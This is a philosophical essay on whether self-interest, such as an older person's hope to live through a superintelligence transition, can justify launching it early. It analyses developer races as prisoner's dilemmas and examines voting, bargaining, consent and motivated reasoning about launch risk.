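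4. The theorist therefore cannot easily reject neutrality between persons while requiring neutrality between times.

A self-interest theorist has to defend himself against two opponents. An impartial moralist asks him to be neutral between people as well as between times, while a defender of the present-aim theory sees no need to be neutral about either. An argument that defeats one opponent tends to help the other. Sidgwick noticed this difficulty in the nineteenth century: if someone may ask why he should give up his own happiness for somebody else's, he may also ask why he should give up a pleasure today for a greater one next year.

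The case for an early transition depends heavily on neutrality between times. Bostrom's 97% limit on the acceptable launch risk, for example, holds only if people do not discount later years. Anyone who accepts that limit for selfish reasons thinks he should care about his later years just as much as his nearer ones. A critic can then ask why he should care so much less about other people than about himself.

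A self-interest theorist can answer by appealing to compensation. If I have a painful operation today and feel better next year, the person who suffered also gets the benefit. If I suffer so that a stranger feels better, nothing compensates me. This real difference between times and persons explains why someone might want to balance gains and losses within a life but not between lives.

The reply is convincing for an operation but less convincing for a thousand years of life after a transition. Later benefits compensate me only if the person who receives them is related to me in whatever way matters. If Parfit is right that this relation weakens as memories and aims change, even great enjoyment in the thirtieth century might do little to compensate the woman who now hopes to experience it.

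### If humanity ended after one's death

Scheffler argues that people depend on future generations much more than they realise. In *The Afterlife* (2012), the lectures behind his book *Death and the Afterlife*, he uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. He asks his audience to imagine living a normal lifespan but knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die.

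He thinks few people would say that this didn't matter because they would not be there. Many would also lose interest in what they were doing. A cancer researcher would have little reason to continue, since she might not find a cure in time and any cure would soon be useless. People working for political reform or trying to keep a tradition alive would be in a similar position. Yet the same researcher happily works towards a cure that she does not expect to live to see, so the prospect of everyone else's death makes her work pointless in a way that the prospect of her own does not.

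The asteroid also kills her family and friends, which could explain her reaction. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than 25 years. Nobody in this case has to die early, but humanity will end when the last generation dies of old age. Most people in the novel become apathetic, and even food, music and sex lose much of their appeal. Scheffler does not insist on every detail, but he finds it plausible that people would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities.

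One objection is that people in the novel grew up expecting humanity to continue, so they may just be disappointed. Scheffler doubts that people who had always known they were the last generation would feel much better. Another is that the youngest would have nobody to care for them in old age, but he thinks that supplying them with robot carers would not make the situation acceptable. He allows that some things would stay important, including relief from severe pain and probably friendship.

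All of this is conjecture about how people would react, as Scheffler admits. People in an infertile world might find other projects and lead better lives than James imagined. But it is hard to believe that most would not care. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Mark Johnston calls such demoralisation understandable whatever one feels about one's own death, because it is a response to a different catastrophe.

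Scheffler concludes that in one respect the survival of humanity matters more to people than their own survival. He does not mean that they are secretly altruists. His point is mainly that they cannot lead worthwhile lives without assuming that others will come after them. A self-interested person therefore has a reason to protect the future, because the value of her own work and plans depends on it. False reassurance would not do. Scheffler thinks that if people could take a drug that made them believe humanity would survive, they would not expect it to make their activities valuable again. (A person who cares only about her own feelings might take the drug.)

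This reason may not change the date the 70-year-old prefers if she cares only about her own welfare. The ten-year delay lowers her chance of taking part by about 20 percentage points and raises humanity's chance of survival by five. To justify waiting, humanity's survival would have to be worth about four times as much to her as taking part. In Scheffler's argument, humanity's survival protects the value of the ordinary life she has left. Suppose she has 15 such years and could expect 1,400 after a successful transition. Even if those 15 years would be worthless without humanity's survival, that survival is worth only about a hundredth as much to her as taking part.

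The result differs for people who do not expect to live until any transition or do not want such a long life. On Scheffler's account, someone like Brin, who thought near immortality would come too late for his generation, has a selfish reason to want the transition to be safe.

People who do expect to take part resemble religious believers in one way. Scheffler suggests that a person needs to believe either in her own survival after death or in humanity's survival, and he warns that people who believe in their own may accept the end of life on Earth too readily. Similarly, someone who expects to live for many centuries has less need of successors to finish her work. But she still needs the launch to succeed, because she would die too if it killed everyone.

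### How far ahead the reason reaches

In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. A doctor assures him that this will not happen for billions of years. Scheffler uses the scene to ask why the end of humanity should matter so much if it comes soon and so little if it comes in the distant future.

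He offers no justification, only a conjecture that people do not know how to think about such long periods. He observes that people seem to need humanity to survive for a healthy and indefinitely long time after they die, but do not insist that it survive forever. A cancer researcher may need to expect a few centuries of future patients to feel that her work is worthwhile, but another billion years of them would add little to that feeling.

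One could try to extend the reason step by step. If my projects matter only because the next generation will benefit, and its projects matter only because of the generation after that, then I seem to have a stake in every later generation. But humanity will not last forever, so if the value of each generation's projects depended completely on the next generation, Alvy would be right that his homework is pointless. Since few people believe that he is right, the dependence must weaken along the way.

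Scheffler's argument gives self-interested people a reason to prevent extinction in the next few centuries, including extinction caused by an early launch. That reason does not grow with the number of people who might live. A person moved only by it would care almost equally about a future of a thousand years and one of a billion years, whereas for Bostrom's utilitarian the second is a million times more important.

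### Three questions about self-interest

Self-interest might guide a person's own life, limit what morality can demand of her, or determine what humanity should do first. An objection that succeeds against one of these uses may fail against another.

Self-interest can guide choices about one's own life, such as paying for cryonics or taking up exercise in the hope of living until the transition. Rachels, Sidgwick and Parfit all challenge the theory that a person's *only* reasons come from his own good. But a utilitarian would usually agree that wanting to live is a reason to look after oneself, and none of the three shows otherwise. The number of future people is hardly relevant to these choices, unless morality requires everyone to spend their time and money on the far future.

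Whether morality does require that is a question about limits, and Mogensen shows how hard it is to set one with a prerogative like Scheffler's. He writes the extra weight on a person's own welfare as a multiple k, so that she should maximise

own welfare + (1/k) × others' welfare

If 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. A person would need a k of more than a hundred million to be permitted to refuse to die for a slightly larger cut. If she also gives a 1% chance to a future with space colonies and simulated minds, far smaller cuts become just as valuable, and she may need a k above 10²⁰.

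Mogensen argues that a huge k would permit too much, even if it is needed to avoid absurd demands. The woman in the earlier example, who is offered a two-year delay, would need a k of about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ to be free to launch at once when 10¹⁶ future people are at stake. The same k would permit her to let everyone now alive die rather than accept a two-in-a-million risk to her own life, which few people would find acceptable.

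Another possible limit is to give less weight to people in the distant future. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends the unpopular view that mere nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives. A constant discount rate makes this effect much too strong. Mogensen calculates that at 1% a year, reducing one living person's risk of death by one in a million is about as valuable as preventing 4 × 10¹⁵ deaths 5,000 years from now. A weaker preference for the near future would avoid that result but leave more of the original demand in place.

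Economists have proposed a different remedy, which is to care more about inequality. The present generation then need not save so much for future people if they will be richer. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Mogensen's paper points out that this would only shift the excessive demands to helping people who are poor today. In one of his examples, a person living on $36,000 a year would have to give up as much as half of it to stop someone who lives on $360 from losing 1%.

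Some philosophers hold that nobody has to do more than a fair share. If every rich person helped the poor, each would need to give only a little, and on their view others' refusal to help does not increase what I owe. Mogensen argues that others' cooperation has the opposite effect when the far future is at stake. Safety work achieves more if later generations are careful too, because humanity then has a better chance of a long future. The demands on each person therefore remain just as heavy if everyone does what they should. Likewise, a ten-year delay is worth much less if the next generation will launch recklessly anyway.

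These arguments show that familiar ways of limiting what morality demands fail when the stakes are large enough, but not that people must accept unlimited demands. Mogensen finds utilitarianism less plausible at the end of his paper than he did before, partly because it places heavy burdens on badly off people who are alive now, by requiring those who could help them to work on the far future. A long delay would place a similar burden on the old. Without the delay, however, there may be nobody in the future who is worse off than they would otherwise have been, because different people will exist. So an old person has a serious complaint about giving up nearly her whole chance of living longer, although it is hard to say where the limit should be. Her complaint is weaker if she wants to launch the transition herself, since she would then be endangering others and not just declining to help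 them.

A person can look after himself without claiming that anyone else should, but someone who says humanity ought to launch early so that he can live is asking billions of people to treat his life as more important than theirs. Rachels's demand for a relevant difference is strongest against this claim. The separateness of persons does not meet that demand, because each of those people is also separate and has only one life. The number of future people is also relevant to humanity's priorities, for anyone who thinks they count, and so is uncertainty about what a delay would achieve. Parfit's argument has little direct bearing on those priorities, since it concerns what one person has reason to want.

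Other kinds of partiality may be easier to defend. In *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, Mogensen (2022) considers whether people may care less about later generations because those generations are less closely related to them. He finds several limitations in this idea when individuals use it, but argues that these largely disappear for decisions that concern the whole global community, such as those about climate change. Perhaps the people now alive may together give their children more weight than strangers in the year 3000. That preference could affect the date of a transition, but it would not give the 70-year-old's life more weight than the 20-year-old's.

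## Whether self-interest can guide a shared decision

In most of the examples so far, one person chooses a date alone. In practice, several companies or governments may be able to start a transition. If each chooses a date based on its own odds, they may all do worse than if none of them had done so.

### Two developers

Suppose two developers are close to building a superintelligence, and each cares only about taking part. Each must choose whether to be careful or rush without knowing what the other will do. The table shows invented figures for their chances of taking part.

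| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 80%, B 80% | A 50%, B 85% |
| A rushes | A 85%, B 50% | A 60%, B 60% |

A gains five percentage points by rushing if B is careful, and ten if B rushes. So A should rush whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up with 60% when both could have had 80%.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit calls a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" if it is certain that, when everyone in a group successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person are achieved less well than if no one had followed it. The self-interest theory is self-defeating in this way in this case, because it gives each developer the aim of doing as well as possible for himself, and when both pursue that aim, each loses 20 points.

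Parfit did not think this refuted the theory. Each developer does better for himself by rushing and is hurt by the other's rushing. The theory is about what each individual has reason to do, and at that level it succeeds. But he added that if people were choosing a code to teach in schools, the self-interest theory would itself imply that they should vote against it. Likewise, a selfish developer should support an enforceable rule against rushing that binds both sides, but should rush if there is no such rule.

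Parfit thought real two-person dilemmas were rare, because each side can usually respond to what the other does. He doubted that the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union was a pure case, since each could see many of the other's weapons and react. Suppose B will rush only if it catches A rushing. A then gains by rushing only if B has less than a 20% chance of catching it. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle. By this calculation, even rather unreliable inspectors could be enough, but they would have to catch any cheating before the launch, because there may be no later chance to retaliate.

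Developers who are only partly selfish can also get into this trouble. Suppose each gives some weight to the other's chance. A developer who gives her own chance more than about 86% of the weight will rush whatever the other does, and one who gives it less than about 71% will always be careful. In between, she should do whatever she expects the other to do. Two moderately selfish developers could therefore both rush because each expects the other to rush.

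Caring about one's family can lead to the same problem. In another of Parfit's cases, two parents who cannot communicate can each save their own child from a lesser harm or the other's child from a greater one. If both save their own, both children suffer the greater harm. A developer who hurries for her mother's sake may be in the same position as one who hurries for her own sake. Parfit concluded that common-sense morality, with its special duties to family and friends, can also be collectively self-defeating. He argued that this cannot happen with a theory that gives everyone the same aims, such as utilitarianism.

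Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity*, disputes Parfit's view that no plausible moral theory can have this defect, arguing that morality sometimes does. If he is right, the defect is not enough to discredit egoism, though it would still leave each developer 20 points worse off.

### If everyone shares one fate

The dilemma exists because rushing helps one developer at the other's expense. The figures in the table would result, for example, if the launch risk were 4% when both developers are careful, 15% when one rushes and 28% when both do, and if the developers also competed for access to the benefits. In this example, each has a five-in-six chance of access when they act alike. When only one rushes, that developer is certain to get access and the other has a chance of about 59%.

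Now suppose everyone who survives has access, no matter who launches. Each developer's chance is then 96% if both are careful, 85% if one rushes and 72% if both do, so neither has a reason to rush. If Yudkowsky was right that there are "no differential choices between humans", selfish developers of the same age should want the safest launch and not mind who launches. If he was wrong, a believable promise to share the benefits would still weaken the selfish reason to race.

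Developers of different ages can disagree about when to launch even if the launch would have the same outcome for all of them. Suppose that a careful launch takes five years longer, and that A has a 40% chance of dying in those years while B has a 1% chance. If both are careful, A's chance of taking part is about 58% and B's is 95%. If A rushes alone, both have an 85% chance. Out of self-interest, A should rush and B should want to stop him. This is an ordinary conflict of interest and not a prisoner's dilemma, because no agreement to be careful would leave A better off.

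### The old and the young

A conflict between age groups is easier to accept when everyone is on each side at some point in their life. A young worker who pays for other people's pensions can expect to draw one later. But a transition happens only once, so a 70-year-old who dies during a delay never gets a turn at benefiting from it.

The young also grow old, which can make their wishes self-defeating. Suppose the launch risk is always 20% and a successful launch gives each survivor 100 more years. A 20-year-old can expect 80 years from a launch today. Now suppose the launch comes when he is 70, and he has a 20% chance of dying before then. He can expect about 45 ordinary years before the launch and 64 more from it, for a total of about 109, so he should want to wait.

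A 20-year-old who wants to wait fifty years will want to launch at once when he reaches 70, but the people who are 20 by then will want to wait another fifty years. If 20-year-olds always decide, the launch never happens. Each generation can then expect only about 57 years of life (if those who reach 70 live to 85), although it could have expected 80 by launching immediately. A generation that expects its successors to keep waiting should therefore launch immediately.

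This problem arises only if a successful launch adds fewer than about 280 years. With 1,400 years to gain, the 20-year-old should want to launch today. Bostrom thinks that competition would probably prevent endless postponement, and that the danger is greater if a single dominant actor or an international body has wide discretion over the date.

### Voting, averaging and bargaining

The three people in the earlier table have yearly chances of dying of 10%, 2% and 0.2%. The first wants to launch now, the second in 1.8 years and the third in 23 years. If any of them can launch alone, the most impatient one sets the date, but other ways of choosing give different results.

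| How they choose | Wait | Chance for the person at high risk | Chance for the person at moderate risk | Chance for the person at low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most impatient person decides | none | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Majority vote | 1.8 years | 70% | 80% | 83% |
| Average of the preferred dates | 8.3 years | 40% | 77% | 90% |
| Highest total of the three chances | none | 80% | 80% | 80% |

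The middle date wins a majority vote because two of the three people prefer it to any later date, and two prefer it to any earlier one. But votes do not measure how much each person has to lose. If two of the three were at low risk, the majority would choose to wait 23 years, and the high-risk person's chance would fall to about 10%.

Averaging the dates rewards exaggeration. The low-risk person could claim to want a wait of 67 years, which would bring the average to the 23 years she really wants. Maximising the total of the chances takes account of how much each person stands to lose, but in this group it gives the high-risk person everything he wants.

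The results of all these methods also depend on who takes part. Children usually cannot vote and people not yet born never can, but both groups would tend to benefit from a delay that improves safety. An election among adults will therefore tend to produce an earlier date than one that included both groups.

People might also bargain. In the first example, a ten-year delay raised a 20-year-old's chance from 80% to 84% and lowered a 70-year-old's from 80% to 60%. The 20-year-old should agree to launch now if the 70-year-old promises him enough to make his life after a successful launch about 5% better. The 70-year-old would still benefit if he gave up less than a quarter of the value of his own life after the launch. Such a deal gives some support to Rand's claim that rational interests do not conflict, since it makes both better off by their own standards.

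But if there are six 20-year-olds for each 70-year-old, he cannot afford the payments. The bargain also assumes that wealth can compensate people for a greater risk of death, and they receive the money only if they survive.

### Consent to a lethal risk

Unanimous consent can justify considerable compulsion. Parfit described a country so overcrowded that everyone would be better off if no couple had more than two children, though each couple would gain by having more. He suggested that people might vote unanimously for compulsory sterilisation after a second child, and that this "might remove what is horrendous in the compulsion". The two developers could consent to an enforced ban on rushing for the same reason. The 70-year-old and the 20-year-old could not both consent to a date without compensation, since any date makes one of them worse off than another date would.

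A patient can consent to dangerous surgery only if she understands the odds, is free to refuse, and is accepting the risk for herself. A launch would have trouble meeting any of these conditions. Experts disagree so much about the launch risk that nobody can tell people what odds they are accepting. If a single refusal can prevent a launch, one person decides for eight billion, and if it can't, those who refuse face the danger anyway. A majority can give a government authority to act, but it cannot consent on behalf of someone who has said no. Parents can consent to treatment for a young child, but normally only if the treatment is good for the child, and a healthy child would usually do better to wait for a safer launch.

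An old person can fairly reply that nobody asked her to consent to a delay either. A rule that requires everybody's agreement for a launch but nobody's for a delay always favours waiting. The usual defence is that a launch exposes people to a new danger, while a delay leaves them with one they already face. That is a reason to require a stronger case for launching, but her death during a delay still matters.

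Most of the American public seems unwilling to consent to rapid AI development. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an organisation that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development. Half expected developers to build AI that matches human experts with minimal safeguards anyway. Neither result measures how much risk people would accept for a much longer life.

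### Gauthier's constrained maximisation

An egoist may reply that sensible egoists would avoid the two developers' trap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes contractarianism as the view that self-interested people who work out what serves them best will act morally and consent to government. David Gauthier (1992) defends a view of this kind in *Morals by agreement*. He starts from the fact that when each person directly pursues her own benefit, everyone often ends up worse off than under some available alternative.

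As Darwall (2022) explains, Gauthier thinks that people who always maximise their own utility often end up with less of it, because others will not make agreements with them that depend on restraint. Gauthier instead recommends "constrained maximisation". A constrained maximiser keeps a mutually beneficial agreement in a prisoner's dilemma if she expects the others to keep it too.

Suppose developer B keeps its agreements but makes them only with those it trusts. If B trusts A and A is honest, each has an 80% chance. If B trusts A and A cheats, A has an 85% chance. If B does not trust A, both rush and each has a 60% chance. A then has a better chance by being honest if B is more than 1.25 times as likely to trust an honest A as a dishonest one. For example, if B would trust an honest A 90% of the time and a dishonest A half the time, A has a 78% chance by being honest and 72.5% by planning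 to cheat.

The difficulty is that once B has agreed and is being careful, A could raise its chance from 80% to 85% by rushing. Gauthier thinks that if it was rational for A to become the kind of developer that keeps its word, it is rational for A to keep it now. Parfit treated the rationality of the disposition and the rationality of the act as separate questions, because someone might do better overall by being trustworthy even though some of the acts that result are worse for him. A launch is a hard case for Gauthier's view, because a developer that succeeds may never need anyone's trust again.

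Even if the view passes that test, it may protect only the parties to the bargain. McClennen (2009) writes in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that Gauthier considers it rational, under certain conditions, to be disposed to follow a *fair* cooperative scheme. Two developers in their seventies could agree to launch early on terms that were fair to each other but terrible for the young. Gauthier would say that the relevant agreement has to include everybody. But a 20-year-old who never agreed to anything can ask why an agreement she *would* have made should bind her, and people not yet born have nothing to offer in return for restraint.

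### The Nonsuppression principle

Yudkowsky also used the prisoner's dilemma to argue for restraint, but he meant that people should refrain from suppressing one another's technologies. He proposed this on the Extropians list after another member, Edwin Evans, suggested that governments might postpone a nanotechnological disaster by banning the technology. In *Principle of Nonsuppression*, Yudkowsky (1999) feared a cycle of retaliation. If den Otter and his allies got AI regulated, Yudkowsky might have "no choice" but to push to regulate nanotechnology. Both technologies would then end up with criminals and renegade states.

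Yudkowsky made the argument more general in *The Singularitarian Principles*. For anyone who loves technology A and hates technology B, there is probably someone who loves B and hates A. If each tries to stop the other, they will waste their efforts on sabotage and leave the future to less far-sighted organisations, so they should leave each other alone. He made an exception for self-defence against projects that deliberately moved against someone's technology.

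Mutual restraint solves a prisoner's dilemma only if both sides prefer it to mutual sabotage. Yudkowsky explained that by "hates" he meant "believes will destroy the world", but someone who believes that about AI gains nothing from an agreement to let people build it. Den Otter replied in much the same way, writing that sabotage would probably get everyone killed, but so would letting Yudkowsky go ahead with AI.

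Yudkowsky therefore needed his other main argument, that suppression does not work because it only moves research to worse people. Den Otter answered that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons had worked well. In his next message to den Otter, Yudkowsky said that people should prevent a technology from spreading but that nobody should suppress its creation. He said he would favour Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, "immediately conquering the world" if it succeeded, to keep the technology from anyone else.

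That exception undoes much of the restraint. If the first to succeed may take control of everyone else, coming second is much worse, and each side has more reason to rush. Den Otter objected that absolute power corrupts even relatively good people. He thought the best way to stop a dangerous technology from spreading was to hold it back for as long as possible.

### Personal stake as a source of bias

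Someone who hopes a transition will save his life may be too ready to believe it is safe. This would be motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence more favourably when they like the conclusion. Yudkowsky was aware of the general danger when he proposed Nonsuppression, writing that "while I'm an idealist, I don't trust my own idealism".

Several people in this debate have described a personal stake. Yudkowsky wanted his grandparents to live until the transition. Amodei has written about his father's death and his own cancer. Häggström has a stake on the other side, since he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom mentions other motives for haste, including profit, glory and influence. None of this shows that anyone's hopes or fears changed his estimate of the risk. Amodei now argues for a slower pace despite his reasons for wanting the benefits soon.

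In American polls, older people are the least keen on rapid AI development, which suggests that the hope of escaping old age does not have a strong effect on public opinion. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% of adults thought AI was moving too fast, including 64% of those under 30. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* puts the figure at 79% for people aged 65 and over, the highest of any age group. In a later poll by YouGov (2026), 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults. A year earlier, according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025), 91% of Baby Boomers wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right, compared with 63% of Millennials and 74% of Generation Z.

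Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026) found that young adults were more sceptical about AI's effects over the next 20 years, while older adults were more unsure. Many of the people in these polls may have been thinking about jobs or chatbots rather than a cure for ageing. The results are evidence against the idea that age makes the general public impatient, but they are weak evidence about the few people who expect a transition in their lifetimes.

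Opinions also vary with people's work. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI professionals. Most of the safety researchers wanted artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. Only about 18 respondents worked in industry and about 10 in safety. Their jobs may have influenced their opinions, but people who already thought AI was dangerous may also have been more likely to choose safety work.

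Even clear evidence of bias would not show that an argument was wrong. If a 70-year-old says that a ten-year delay would cut his chance of taking part from 80% to 60%, a 20-year-old can check the calculation. Bias matters more when other people have to trust his judgement, as they often must with an estimate of the launch risk.

Suppose the person with a 2% chance of dying each year should launch when the risk falls below about 17%. The evidence supports an estimate of 25%, but wishful thinking leads her to estimate 15%, so she launches at once instead of waiting about four years. Her mistake lowers her own chance of taking part by less than two percentage points, but it exposes everyone else to a launch risk of 25% instead of about 17%. She therefore has much less reason than they do to want her bias corrected.

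One partial safeguard is to get estimates from people with opposite stakes. If an old developer who hopes AI will save him and a critic who expects it to kill him reached similar figures, wishful thinking would be a less likely explanation for either. Yudkowsky thought that humans, with their evolved emotions, could not trust themselves to guide the future without safeguards, and he gave this as a reason not to suppress other people's technologies. It is at least as good a reason not to let anyone launch a technology based on their own estimate, because people can lift a mistaken ban.
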